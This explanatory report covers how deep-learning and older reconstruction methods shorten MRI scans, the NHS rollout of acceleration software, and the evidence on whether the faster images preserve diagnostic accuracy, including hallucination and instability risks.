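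The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine is sponsoring an independent evaluation of the English centres. PIRU, a health policy research unit, lists the evaluation among its current projects in *Evaluation of Community Diagnostic Centres*.

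## How software shortens an MRI scan

Radiographers could always have shortened an MRI scan by taking fewer measurements, but the images would have been too grainy to read or shown one part of the body on top of another. Engineers have worked on this problem for more than 30 years, and many of the AI products build on their older solutions. Hospitals still use those solutions on scanners that cannot run the AI.

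### How the scanner collects its data

An MRI scanner's receiver coils (the antennas around the patient) pick up radio signals from a whole slice of the body at once. To locate the source of the signals, the scanner uses magnetic gradients, which make the magnetic field slightly stronger on one side of the body than on the other.

Along one direction, a gradient makes nuclei in different places give off signals of different frequencies, so a single reading is enough to tell them apart. For the other direction, the scanner applies a brief gradient before the reading, which puts the signals out of step by an amount that depends on where they come from. The scanner cannot work out these shifts from one reading, so it must repeat the measurement many times, using a different gradient strength each time, as *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance physics for clinicians* explains.

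Each reading fills one line of k-space, the grid that holds the scanner's raw data. Each point in the grid records how strongly one pattern of stripes, with a particular width and direction, is present across the whole picture. Points near the centre represent broad stripes, which make up large shapes and overall brightness, and points near the edge represent fine stripes, which make up texture and sharp boundaries. Every point therefore holds some information about the complete image, as *k-Space tutorial* notes. A half-filled grid still gives a whole picture, but with faults in it.

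Once the grid is full, a computer applies an inverse Fourier transform, which adds up all the stripe patterns at their measured strengths to produce the image. The image shows finer detail when the lines extend farther from the centre of k-space, and it can cover a wider area when neighbouring lines are closer together.

### What sets the scan time

For one series of pictures, the time is:

**scan time = (TR × lines × averages) ÷ (echo train length × R)**

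- **TR**, the repetition time, is the time between one radio pulse that excites a slice and the next.
- **Lines** is the number of lines in the full k-space grid.
- **Averages** is the number of times the scanner measures each line. Random noise partly cancels out when the computer averages the results.
- **Echo train length** is the number of lines the scanner reads after each excitation. In the simplest scans it is 1.
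- **R**, the acceleration factor, is the number of lines in the full grid divided by the number the scanner actually collects. If it collects every other line, R is 2.

Suppose TR is 4 seconds, the grid has 320 lines, the scanner measures each line twice, and it reads 16 lines after each excitation. The series takes 4 × 320 × 2 ÷ 16 = 160 seconds. If the scanner collects only a quarter of the lines, R is 4 and the time falls to 40 seconds. An examination with five such series would need 3 minutes 20 seconds of scanning instead of 13 minutes 20 seconds.

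The real saving is a little smaller, because the scanner usually collects extra lines for calibration. *Parallel MR Imaging* (Deshmane, Gulani and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a head scan that took 97 seconds in full. With R = 2 and 24 calibration lines, it took 57 seconds rather than half the full time, 48.5 seconds.

The other terms in the formula are harder to change. TR affects the contrast between tissues, so shortening it can hide what the doctor is looking for. Switching the gradients faster would take enormous electrical power and could stimulate the patient's nerves. A long echo train blurs the image because the signal fades while the scanner is still reading it. Leaving out the outermost lines of k-space loses fine detail. The number of averages and R are the easiest to change, but using either to shorten the scan leaves the computer with less data.

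### The cost of collecting less data

Taking fewer averages makes the picture grainier. Skipping lines also makes it grainier and causes aliasing, in which parts of the body appear in the wrong place. Wider gaps between the lines of k-space shrink the area the image can cover. If the body is larger than that area, the parts outside it fold back into the picture. At R = 2, the back of a patient's head may appear over the forehead. At R = 4, up to four points in the body share each pixel.

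Even when the computer separates the overlapping parts correctly, the image has more noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the real signal with the random variation around it, falls by a factor of g√R. The √R comes from taking fewer measurements. The geometry factor, g, is at least 1 and depends on how well the signals from the receiver coils distinguish the overlapping points. It is usually highest in the middle of the body. If R is 4 and g is 1.5, the ratio falls to a third of its original value, because 1.5 × √4 = 3.

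The table applies this to the 160-second series.

| Averages | R | Scan time | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 160 s | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 80 s | 71% |
| 2 | 2 | 80 s | 71% at best |
| 2 | 4 | 40 s | 50% at best, 33% if g = 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 s | 35% at best, 24% if g = 1.5 |

Dropping one of the two averages saves as much time as skipping every other line and adds no more noise than skipping does, but it causes no aliasing. A series that uses more than one average can therefore be shortened with software that only removes noise. If a series already uses a single average, the scanner has to skip lines instead, and the software has to remove aliasing as well as noise.

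### Parallel imaging

Parallel imaging came into use around 2000 and is still the standard way to undo aliasing. It uses an array of receiver coils, typically between four and a few dozen. Each coil picks up the nearest tissue most strongly, so each produces a differently shaded version of the same aliased image.

One common method, SENSE (sensitivity encoding), treats the overlap as a set of equations. Suppose points A and B in the body share a pixel. Coil 1 picks up A at 80% strength and B at 30%, while coil 2 picks up A at 30% and B at 80%. If coil 1 records 95 and coil 2 records 70, then:

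0.8A + 0.3B = 95
0.3A + 0.8B = 70

The only solution is A = 100 and B = 50. The computer repeats this for every group of overlapping points. It needs at least one equation for each unknown, so R cannot be larger than the number of coils.

The same example shows where g comes from. If noise raises coil 1's reading from 95 to 96, the answer for A rises by about 1.5. If the coils were more alike, with each picking up one point at 60% and the other at 50%, the same one-unit error would change A by about 5.5. The more alike the coils are in how they pick up the two points, the more the calculation amplifies the noise.

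SENSE also needs an accurate map of each coil's sensitivity, usually from a quick scan beforehand. If the patient moves after that scan, the map no longer matches their position, and faint copies of the anatomy can remain in the image.

The other common method is GRAPPA (generalized autocalibrating partially parallel acquisitions), which fills in the missing lines of k-space before the computer makes an image. Each coil's uneven sensitivity spreads information across neighbouring points in k-space, so the computer can estimate a missing point from a weighted sum of the neighbouring points measured by all the coils. The scanner collects every line in a small region near the centre of k-space, and the computer finds the weights that best predict the known points there, then uses them to fill the gaps. GRAPPA does not need a sensitivity map, which makes it more reliable when patients move and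 in areas with little signal, such as the lungs.

In practice, GRAPPA scans collect every second or third line, according to *High-Resolution Simultaneous Multi-Slice Accelerated Turbo Spin-Echo Musculoskeletal Imaging*. In head images that Deshmane and colleagues made with 12 coils, the noise was visibly worse at R = 3 than at R = 2, and ghost-like copies began to appear at R = 4. Three-dimensional scans can be accelerated more because the scanner can skip lines in two directions. Cutting an ordinary series like the one in the example from 160 seconds to 40 would be ambitious with parallel imaging alone.

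### Imaging several slices at once

An MRI series is a stack of slices, and the scanner normally excites each slice separately. Simultaneous multi-slice imaging excites two or more at once and uses the differences between the coils to separate the slices' signals. Researchers first demonstrated this in a volunteer's leg in 2001, according to *Simultaneous multislice (SMS) imaging techniques* (Barth, Breuer and colleagues, 2015).

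A scanner usually images many slices within each TR, and if the stack is too big to fit, it has to run the series again for the remaining slices. Exciting two slices at a time can save time by making the second run unnecessary. This saving does not come from R. Radiographers can shorten TR instead, but they usually avoid this because it changes the contrast, as *Accelerated musculoskeletal magnetic resonance imaging with deep learning-based image reconstruction* explains.

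This method avoids the √R loss because the scanner does not skip any lines. It still amplifies noise when the slices are close together, because the coils then detect them in almost the same way. The energy of the radio pulses also rises in proportion to the number of slices unless engineers redesign the pulses, and scanners have to stay within safety limits on how much energy the body absorbs.

In a programme that began in December 2021, NHS England paid for acceleration software on 47 MRI scanners in North West England. Some of the scanners could not run the AI versions and got multi-slice imaging instead. Jackson and Hutton found in *Rapid implementation of MR AAT in NHS North West England* that the safety restrictions hampered multi-slice imaging on 3-tesla scanners at two hospitals. (Most hospital scanners are 1.5 or 3 tesla.) Multi-slice imaging works best for joints, where a dedicated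 coil surrounds the knee or wrist. Combined with parallel imaging, it can make joint scans four times as fast without loss of diagnostic accuracy.

### Compressed sensing

Parallel imaging gets its extra information from the coils, while compressed sensing relies on the structure of medical images. Lustig, Donoho and Pauly (2007), in *Sparse MRI*, used the same property that lets a photograph be stored in a small file. After a suitable mathematical transform, most of the numbers that describe an image are close to zero, and a few large ones contain nearly all the information. An image that needs so few numbers should also need fewer measurements.

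For this to work, the scanner has to skip lines at random. Regular gaps produce a clear second copy of the anatomy, which looks just as much like a real image as the first. Irregular gaps scatter the aliasing across the picture so that it looks like noise. The scanner still collects all of the centre of k-space. The computer then searches for the image *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

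**‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖Ψx‖₁**

Here *y* is the measured data and *A* is the calculation that predicts what the scanner would measure for a given image. The first part is the mismatch between that prediction and the measured data. The second part is smaller for images that the transform Ψ can represent with few large numbers. The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts.

Compressed sensing shortens scans most when the images are very simple in this sense, as angiograms are, with bright blood vessels on a mostly dark background. In an early demonstration, Donoho, Pauly and Lustig cut the time for angiography fivefold (*Rapid MR Imaging with "Compressed Sensing" and Randomly Under-Sampled 3DFT Trajectories*).

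The weight λ is difficult to choose. If it is too small, noise and aliasing remain, and if it is too large, the image looks smooth and blurred. According to *Reconstruction techniques for accelerating dynamic cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging* (Phair, Botnar and Prieto, 2025), no single value suits every type of scan. Reconstruction can also be slow, because the computer improves the image in many small steps. The transform is a general rule chosen in advance. A common choice, the wavelet transform, is also used to compress photographs, and it contains no information about what a prostate or a knee looks like.

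### Reconstruction with a trained neural network

Deep-learning reconstruction replaces the general rule with one that a neural network learns from examples. It starts from the same description of the measurement:

**y = Ax + noise**

The unknown *x* is the true image and *y* is the k-space data. *A* shades the image according to each coil's sensitivity, applies the Fourier transform, and then discards the lines that the scanner did not collect. The computer has to calculate *x* from *y* and *A*. With one coil and R = 4, it would have a quarter as many measurements as unknown pixels, so countless images would fit the data perfectly. Using several coils narrows the choice, but noise still leaves many images that fit about equally well. Training helps the network pick a likely one.

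To train the network, developers usually start with complete scans. They delete most of the lines from each one, perhaps three out of every four, and keep the complete image as the right answer. The network produces an image from the incomplete data. A program then compares this image with the complete one and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. It repeats this for a large collection of scans. The training is slow, but the finished network can reconstruct a new patient's scan in seconds. GRAPPA also learns to fill gaps, but only from a few lines of the scan in progress and only using weighted sums.

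A complete scan is not always possible. For instance, a scanner cannot fill all of k-space for every moment of a heartbeat. One solution is to split the measurements from an incomplete scan into two sets. The network reconstructs an image from one set, and the program tests how well that image predicts the other.

Many of the leading methods use an unrolled network, which alternates between the learned clean-up and the known physics of the scanner:

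1. The computer fills the missing lines with zeros and makes a first image, which is blurred and full of aliasing.
2. A neural network cleans up the image.
3. The computer applies *A* to the cleaned image to calculate what the scanner would have measured if this image were correct. It compares the result with *y* and adjusts the image to reduce the mismatch.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

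If *C* is the clean-up network, one round looks like this:

**z = C(x), then new x = z − η Aᴴ(Az − y)**

The term *Az − y* is the mismatch, *Aᴴ* converts it from k-space back into an image, and η sets the size of the correction. If the scanner measured 10 at a point in k-space and the cleaned image implies 7, the correction moves the image towards one that would give 10.

Unrolled networks work in repeated rounds, as compressed sensing does, but developers write the rounds out, or "unroll" them, into one chain and train it as a whole. Each clean-up step therefore learns to work with the corrections that follow it. The first such method for MRI was the variational network, according to *Deep learning-based reconstruction of highly accelerated 3D MRI* (Ahn, 2022). Phair and colleagues describe a later one that reconstructed 30 frames of a beating heart within 10 seconds, although the scanner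 had collected only one-eleventh of the data for each frame. Its results were better than those of the leading older methods.

The check in step 3 can use only the lines the scanner measured. If the network adds or removes a detail that would have shown up mainly in the skipped lines, the computer has little data to compare it with. The check therefore reduces the risk of false details but does not eliminate it.

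### Denoising a finished image

Other software uses a neural network to remove noise after the scanner has made an image in the ordinary way. Developers train the network on pairs of noisy and clean images. The software has no k-space data, so it cannot compare its result with the measurements.

With this type of software, the radiographer typically shortens the scan by taking fewer averages, or by raising R to a level where parallel imaging can still undo the aliasing. The network then only has to reduce the extra graininess. The main danger is that it smooths away a small abnormality along with the noise. But the software is much easier to add to an existing scanner, because it only needs the images.

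The Department of Health and Social Care says the NHS software needs "less data to achieve a high-quality image". This is true of both types. A scan with one average instead of two uses half the data, even though the scanner still fills every line of k-space.

Neither type of software is clearly faster. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* (Fransen, Roest and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of products on sale. Those that remove noise cut scan times by 38% to 86%, and those that work on raw data by 19% to 96%. The highest figure came from a heart scan that fell from 176 seconds to 6.7. These percentages depend heavily on the original scan time, since a hospital that starts with a slow scan can easily report a large cut. Savings are more modest for common examinations, at about 50% for knees and 30% to 50% for the prostate, according to the trade publication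 Diagnostic Imaging (2026). In the worked example, using one average instead of two would be enough to halve the time.

### What the main products do

Different products let radiographers change different terms in the scan-time formula, though manufacturers tend to advertise them all as making scans faster and images better.

| Product | Company | Works on | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR Recon DL | GE HealthCare | Raw data | Removing noise and ripples, sharpening |
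| Sonic DL | GE HealthCare | Undersampled raw data | Making images from fewer lines |
| Deep Resolve Gain | Siemens Healthineers | Raw data | Removing noise |
| Deep Resolve Sharp | Siemens Healthineers | Low-resolution scans | Adding sharpness |
| Deep Resolve Boost | Siemens Healthineers | Raw data | Making images from fewer lines, removing noise |
| SmartSpeed AI | Philips | Raw data | Making images from fewer lines, removing noise |
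| AiCE | Canon Medical Systems | Reconstructed images | Removing noise |
| SwiftMR | AIRS Medical | Finished image files | Removing noise |

Boost, SmartSpeed AI and Sonic DL mainly allow a higher R. *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology* classes Boost and SmartSpeed AI as "physics-driven", meaning that, like unrolled networks, they use a model of the measurement. It describes SmartSpeed AI as a hybrid of deep learning and older iterative reconstruction. GE first sold Sonic DL for heart scans, where patients have to hold their breath and a high R is especially useful. GE researchers have also published work on unrolled networks, including DL-Speed, the network in Ahn's paper.

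With Deep Resolve Sharp, the scanner collects fewer of the outer lines of k-space, which shortens the scan but would normally reduce detail. A network trained on high-resolution images restores the sharpness. Siemens also sells Deep Resolve Gain. Jackson and Hutton's glossary suggests that Gain, unlike Boost, does not use AI to remove noise, but the chest radiology review lists Gain as deep learning.

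Experts also disagree about how to classify AIR Recon DL, which in September 2020 became one of the first of these products approved for general clinical use. The chest radiology review calls it post-processing, while Fransen and colleagues group it with products that reconstruct raw data. *Artificial intelligence based image quality enhancement in liver MRI* contrasts it with post-processing. The disagreement seems to be about what the categories mean. The software is part of the scanner's own reconstruction and receives k-space data, but its task is to remove noise and the ripples that appear near sharp edges. Its benefit is therefore closer to that of a denoiser. It allows fewer averages or a higher R despite the added noise, while parallel imaging still deals with the aliasing.

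SwiftMR is easier to classify, although Fransen and colleagues list it under both headings. It works on files in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, according to *Examining the Effect of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*. It can therefore process images from any manufacturer's scanner at any field strength.

### Research since these products

The NHS began buying acceleration software in 2021, and the technique has advanced since then. *Deep Learning Methods for Parallel Magnetic Resonance Image Reconstruction* (Sodickson and Akçakaya, 2019) reported that relatively few researchers had combined neural networks with data from several coils, even though ordinary accelerated scans depended on those coils. By the end of 2025, unrolled networks that use multi-coil data were well established. *FLAT* (2025) describes newer designs, including transformers, which are better at relating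 distant parts of an image.

Researchers have also adapted diffusion models, the type of AI behind many image generators. A diffusion model is trained to turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. For MRI, the computer also compares the image with the measured data during these steps. Developers can train such a model on good images alone, without an incomplete scan to match each one. Phair and colleagues found promising results for still organs but little work on moving ones.

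Two lines of work from 2026 try to improve unrolled networks. More rounds of clean-up and checking give the network more capacity, but training a long chain of rounds takes a lot of computer memory. *Scalable Unrolled Chains for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) uses the same clean-up network in every round and gives it the round number, so it can act differently in early and late rounds.

Others have borrowed from foundation models, large networks already trained on huge collections of images. *Are Natural-Domain Foundation Models Effective for Accelerated Cardiac MRI Reconstruction?* (2026) uses one in the clean-up step of an unrolled network. Lamb and Doneva found in *FM-Recon* (November 2026) that features from such models improved reconstructions of the beating heart. The benefit was clearest at moderate acceleration, so the models may help less in the fastest scans, where the missing data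 is hardest to replace.

### Which scanners are compatible

Each manufacturer's own software runs only on its scanners. Within one brand, compatibility depends on the scanner model, the version of its operating software and sometimes the computer hardware. The hospital also needs a licence.

Of the 27 scanners Jackson and Hutton studied in the North West programme, 18 received AI software and nine received only older methods such as multi-slice imaging. Even scanners of the same model received different methods. Siemens Sola scanners with software version XA51 got Deep Resolve, but one in Bolton with XA30 got multi-slice imaging and compressed sensing. Philips scanners with version R11.1 got SmartSpeed AI, while one with 5.7.2 got only compressed sensing.

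Hospitals can make an old scanner compatible by upgrading its hardware, but this is expensive. The licences for the 18 AI scanners cost £1.67 million, or about £93,000 each. Two of the scanners were near the end of their lives and also needed a complete hardware refresh, which brought the total to £2.74 million. The refresh cost over £500,000 per scanner, more than half the price of a new machine in the health department's 2024 costing.

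The claim that 54% of compatible scanners have the software is therefore hard to interpret. The Department of Health and Social Care does not say how many scanners are compatible, or whether it counts those that would first need new hardware. Suppose 270 of 500 compatible scanners, or 54%, had the software. If trusts then updated 50 older machines to a compatible version without buying the AI licence, the share would fall to 49%, although no scanner had lost the software. The share also depends on which products the NHS is willing to use, because nearly every MRI scanner would be compatible if it counted SwiftMR.

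A compatible scanner may not speed up every type of scan, because companies develop and test their software for particular types. AIR Recon DL, for example, was first available for two-dimensional scans, and *Diagnostic performance of deep learning–based reconstruction algorithm in 3D MR neurography* tested a prototype that extended it to three-dimensional ones.

The software shortens a scan only after staff change the scanner's settings. In the North West, physicists and senior radiographers tested faster versions of the most common examinations on healthy volunteers, in sessions of three to eight hours. Radiologists or reporting radiographers compared the new images with those from the existing settings. A faster series replaced the old one only if its images were at least as good and it was robust to common image faults.

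Trusts could then copy the new settings to other scanners of the same make with the right licences. The team did not try to copy them between trusts, because hospitals scan the same part of the body in different ways and each manufacturer's software works differently. Each trust that joins the rollout therefore has to repeat much of this work.

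## Whether the faster images can be trusted

The Department of Health and Social Care says the AI software lets hospitals carry out more scans "while maintaining image quality". It cites no study and does not say which products hospitals use or how much they shorten each series. Published research on similar software mostly supports the claim if image quality means how good the images look to radiologists. Fewer studies have checked whether radiologists find as many tumours in the faster images as in standard ones.

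### Two ways to measure image quality

The cheaper way is to calculate how closely a fast image matches a full-length scan of the same patient. One common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

**PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(peak² ÷ mean squared error)**

Here *peak* is the highest possible pixel brightness, and the mean squared error is the average squared difference between pixels in the same position in the two images. The score is in decibels (dB), and a higher score means a closer match. Another common score, the structural similarity index, compares the images' brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. It equals 1 when the images are identical.

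Both scores are averages over the whole image, so a small lesion hardly affects them. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculate how small the effect on PSNR is. If a lesion takes up a fraction *f* of the volume, and the squared error inside it is *r* times the error elsewhere, the extra error lowers the score by:

**10 × log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)) dB**

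A small stroke about 6 mm across has a volume of roughly 100 mm³, or 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. If the software erased it, and the squared error there was 100 times that elsewhere, the score would fall by only 0.03 dB, while typical scores are above 30 dB. The formula also counts errors in both directions equally, so removing a bright lesion lowers the score no more than adding an equally bright patch of noise.

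The other way is to have radiologists judge the images, preferably without knowing which came from the faster scan. In many of these studies they rate sharpness, noise and overall quality on a scale such as 1 to 5. In a stricter test they look for disease, and researchers compare their answers with biopsy results or another reference. Researchers usually summarise the results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen patient with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect reading.

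Calculated scores and radiologists' opinions can diverge. Azizi, Borooghani and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Image Quality of Deep Learning Reconstruction Against Conventional Reconstruction*, include a British study in which GE's AIR Recon DL cut a prostate series from 362 seconds to 244. The researchers tried three strengths of noise removal on 40 men:

| Version | Signal-to-noise ratio (median) | Radiologists' rating out of 5 (mean) |
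|---|---|---|
| Standard scan | 10.1 | 3.23 |
| Fast, low strength | 11.7 | 3.58 |
| Fast, medium strength | 14.1 | 3.78 |
| Fast, high strength | 18.7 | 3.38 |

The highest strength gave by far the best signal-to-noise ratio, but radiologists preferred the medium strength. Although the differences in rating are small for a study of 40 men, a hospital that chose its settings by signal-to-noise ratio alone would have picked the version that radiologists rated lowest of the three fast ones.

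Radiologists also disagree with one another. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public contest for reconstruction software, six radiologists ranked the entries by how well they showed disease. Mai and colleagues reported that the radiologists' agreement was 0.46 for fourfold acceleration and 0.39 for eightfold, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. In the same year, researchers at New York University reported that fourfold accelerated knee scans were interchangeable with standard ones, meaning that switching between the two types of scan changed the findings no more than switching radiologists did. AuntMinnie's *AI reconstruction to prove true disrupter to MRI practice* describes a follow-up to the university's work across several hospitals and manufacturers.

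Few researchers have checked whether a high score predicts a correct reading. Of the 263 brain studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed, 57 used human readers, and only 18 recorded both a calculated score and a radiologist's assessment of the same data. The count of 18 is a minimum because the reviewers relied mainly on titles and abstracts. None of the 263 studies reported how closely the scores tracked radiologists' diagnoses.

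### The prostate studies

Researchers have studied the prostate more thoroughly than most other organs. *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most demanding tests so far. Eight experienced radiologists looked for cancer in scans of 120 men from Groningen in the Netherlands. Biopsies had shown that 25 of the men had clinically significant cancer.

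The researchers imitated faster scans by discarding data from full ones. For threefold acceleration they kept one of three averages, and for sixfold they also discarded half of the remaining lines of k-space. A neural network then reconstructed the images. They did this only for the T2-weighted series, which shows the anatomy of the prostate. The radiologists judged this series first alone, then with a full-length diffusion-weighted series, which shows how freely water moves through the tissue. Many tumours restrict this movement.

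| | Full scan | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the T2-weighted series (min:s) | 3:18–8:40 | 1:06–2:53 | 0:33–1:27 |
| AUC, T2-weighted series alone | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| AUC, with full-length diffusion series | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Overall quality rating out of 4 | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |

The radiologists thought the faster images looked at least as good, but they were slightly worse at identifying the men with cancer when using them. This decline was not statistically significant for the T2-weighted series (p = 0.08), and van Lohuizen and colleagues conclude that sixfold acceleration preserved diagnostic performance. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the study included only 25 cancers and its direct comparison of full and sixfold scans is compatible with anything from a gain of 0.05 in AUC to a loss of 0.12. The radiologists also agreed with each other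 less on the sixfold T2-weighted images, and much less in one of the three groups.

The diffusion series made up for about half of the loss. Radiologists normally have both series, so the third row of the table is closer to real practice, though it does not show what would happen if a hospital accelerated both. The test may also have been too harsh in one respect, because the simulated fast scans kept any movement from the long ones, and a man has less time to move during an actual fast scan.

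Other studies point the same way, but their evidence is weaker. Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues (2025), in *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, reviewed 33 studies, in which the accelerated T2-weighted scans took between 13% and 64% of the usual time. Pooled ratings showed no significant difference in quality between AI and conventional images. Thirteen studies compared the standard 1-to-5 suspicion scores, and most found good agreement or no significant difference. In one, the score changed for 6% of patients, mostly because radiologists moved uncertain cases up or down. The typical T2-weighted study tested only about 46 people, and studies with favourable findings appeared more likely to be published.

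Azizi and colleagues pooled five prostate studies with 602 participants and also found no overall difference. But their margin of error was about two standard deviations in either direction, wide enough to hide a large gain or loss. More usefully, they found that at equal scan times the AI images tended to look better than conventional ones, and that each further multiple of speed took away about half a standard deviation of quality. On that trend, the advantage would disappear at between five and six times the normal speed. They call the analysis exploratory, and a single extreme product could have shaped it. One of the five studies used a network to replace a 750-second scan with a 75-second one, and radiologists rated the results clearly worse.

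### Brain, liver, breast and joints

*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* tested Deep Resolve, a Siemens product that NHS hospitals have installed, on brain and spine scans. Four radiologists compared 113 pairs of fast and conventional series from 26 patients without knowing which was which. The fast series took half the time and looked as good. This is direct evidence for the official claim, but it comes from one scanner over three weeks, and the radiologists rated image quality rather than looking for disease.

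Mai and colleagues describe a comparison that came closer to a diagnostic test. Emergency and hospital patients each had a two-minute and a ten-minute brain scan, and two radiologists reached the same main diagnosis from both scans in 65 of 66 cases. They found more noise and distortion in the fast images but less blurring from movement, which matters for patients who are confused or in pain. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that could have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. This may have been due to the fast scan's thicker slices rather than the software.

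Small spots also matter in cancer, because a single small metastasis in the brain can change a patient's treatment. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* compared two AI reconstructions. Three radiologists marked a total of 244 false metastases with the newer one and 332 with the older one, while the share of real metastases they found did not change significantly. Evidence for one AI reconstruction product therefore does not automatically apply to another.

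Shorter scans are especially useful for the liver because it moves as the patient breathes. In *Deep learning-enhanced super-resolution diffusion-weighted liver MRI*, 193 patients had both a normal diffusion scan and one that took half the time because it used fewer averages. Radiologists found lesions easier to see on the faster scan. *Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors* cites a liver examination that also took half the usual time and kept its sensitivity for malignant lesions. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning reconstruction improves detection of focal liver lesions in hepatobiliary phase*, reported better detection than with conventional images. Their study included 53 patients at one hospital, and one author works for GE HealthCare, which sells such software.

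The breast studies are less informative about missed cancers. Olthof, Nickel and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enhanced T1-Weighted Imaging for Breast MRI at 1.5T*, had two radiologists rate images from 52 women and men already known to have breast cancer. The radiologists were not searching for unknown tumours, so the study can show that a known tumour looks sharp but not how often one would be missed. Hall (2026), in *Breast MRI Study Reveals 29 Percent Reduction in Scan Time*, reports better signal and lesion contrast from a faster diffusion scan before surgery. The hospital had changed the scanning method as well as the reconstruction, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the AI. *Advancing breast cancer diagnosis* found that AI-reconstructed diffusion images were good at separating benign from malignant lesions of 1 cm or more. The paper describes the work as a proof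 of concept and calls for larger studies at several hospitals.

Joint scans make up much of the routine work of an MRI department, though they are not a cancer use. In *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols*, 88 patients had a standard examination and two faster ones. Four radiologists found 98–100% of the rotator cuff tears seen on the standard scan at twofold acceleration, and 95–98% at fourfold. The faster scans were real, which makes this stronger evidence than a simulation, but any tear that the standard scan missed would not have been counted.

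### How the software can mislead a radiologist

A network can remove a real feature because it resembles noise. Ursprung and colleagues warn that smoothing can hide subtle signs of prostate cancer next to the capsule, the organ's outer layer. Over-smoothing could also lead to an unnecessary biopsy, because it can make healthy tissue look like smudged charcoal, as some tumours deeper in the prostate do.

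Faster MRI images can have sharper edges without showing the tissue inside them more clearly. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, software sharpened the outlines of structures around the eye in scans that were up to 75% faster, but the more experienced of two radiologists still preferred the conventional images for detail within the tissue.

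Invented features, which researchers call hallucinations, are a more serious problem. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) cites a published case in which reconstruction software made a joint's cartilage appear to be peeling away from the bone when it was not. The network has learned what joints usually look like, and it fills in missing data with something plausible. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) explains that the risk grows with acceleration because the network relies more on what it learned in training.

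A network may also do badly on anything it rarely saw in training, such as an unusual disease, an implant or another manufacturer's scanner. Mai and colleagues found that none of the named datasets in the brain studies covered acute stroke or bleeding, so a developer who trains and tests on them will not learn how the software handles those conditions. Van Lohuizen and colleagues trained their network on scans from New York and tested it in Groningen, but this was a modest test of unfamiliar data because both hospitals used Siemens scanners of the same field strength.

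Measurements taken from the images can change even when the images look fine. The faster liver scans gave lower diffusion values for both benign and malignant lesions. Doctors treat a low value as a sign of cancer, so a hospital that keeps its old threshold could start to classify some benign lesions as suspicious. *AI Is Making MRI Smarter* (Pierce, 2026) describes an August 2026 study in which AI reconstruction altered the texture measurements that researchers use to characterise tumours. Ursprung and colleagues found that cancer-detection AI trained on conventional prostate images did worse on AI-reconstructed ones, even when those looked better to people. Hospitals that adopt both reconstruction and detection software would need to test them together.

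### The instability tests

The best-known warning about these networks came from the mathematician Vegard Antun and colleagues in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020). They tested six networks for MRI and CT in three ways:

- A computer searched for a tiny change to the input, almost invisible to the eye, that would do the most damage to the output. In several networks such changes produced severe distortions.
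- The researchers added a small detail, such as a mark standing in for a tumour, to see whether it survived reconstruction. Some networks blurred or lost it.
- They gave the networks more measurements than in training. Some produced worse images, although more data ought to help.

The first test drew the most attention and the most criticism. Finding the worst possible disturbance gives little indication of how often it occurs, and ordinary scanner noise, being random, is very unlikely to take that exact form. Martin Genzel, Jan Macdonald and Maximilian März replied in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?* that standard networks could withstand both random noise and deliberately chosen disturbances about as well as an established method related to compressed sensing, and that adding noise to the training data helped.

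In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021), Mohammad Zalbagi Darestani, Akshay Chaudhari and Reinhard Heckel ran the same kind of test on older methods and found them vulnerable too. Old and new methods also lost a similar amount of quality when tuned on one set of scans and used on another. Methods with better overall image quality recovered fine details better, which weakens the idea that networks score well by sacrificing small features.

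Despite these replies, *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction Under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) found that networks could be made to lose detail relevant to diagnosis. It used disturbances that could plausibly occur in a scanner, including small rotations of the patient, and aimed them at those parts of the image. An advanced unrolled network was about as sensitive as a simpler one.

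No design can remove the problem completely, for reasons set out in later mathematical work. Suppose two patients, one with a small tumour and one without, would give almost identical data in a fast scan. A method that tells them apart must react strongly to tiny differences in the data, so a little noise can also mislead it, while one that ignores such differences will produce nearly the same picture for both patients and be wrong about one of them. Ursprung and colleagues conclude that no method can combine perfect accuracy, stability and freedom from hallucinations, but that conventional acceleration calls for similar caution. The practical remedy is to collect enough data to tell such patients apart.

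### What protects patients

Many products check the image against the scanner's measurements, but a false image can pass this check. In a simplified example, a picture has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. Healthy tissue might have the values 5 and 5, and a lesion might make them 2 and 8. Both pictures match the measurement, so the check cannot show which is right.

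Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used this weakness to flag doubtful findings. In *Mind the Detail*, they showed that existing methods can miss small and rare abnormalities, and then had a computer generate several different images that all fitted the same data. If a lesion appears in only some of them, the data are not enough to tell whether it is there, and a radiologist knows to look again or repeat the series.

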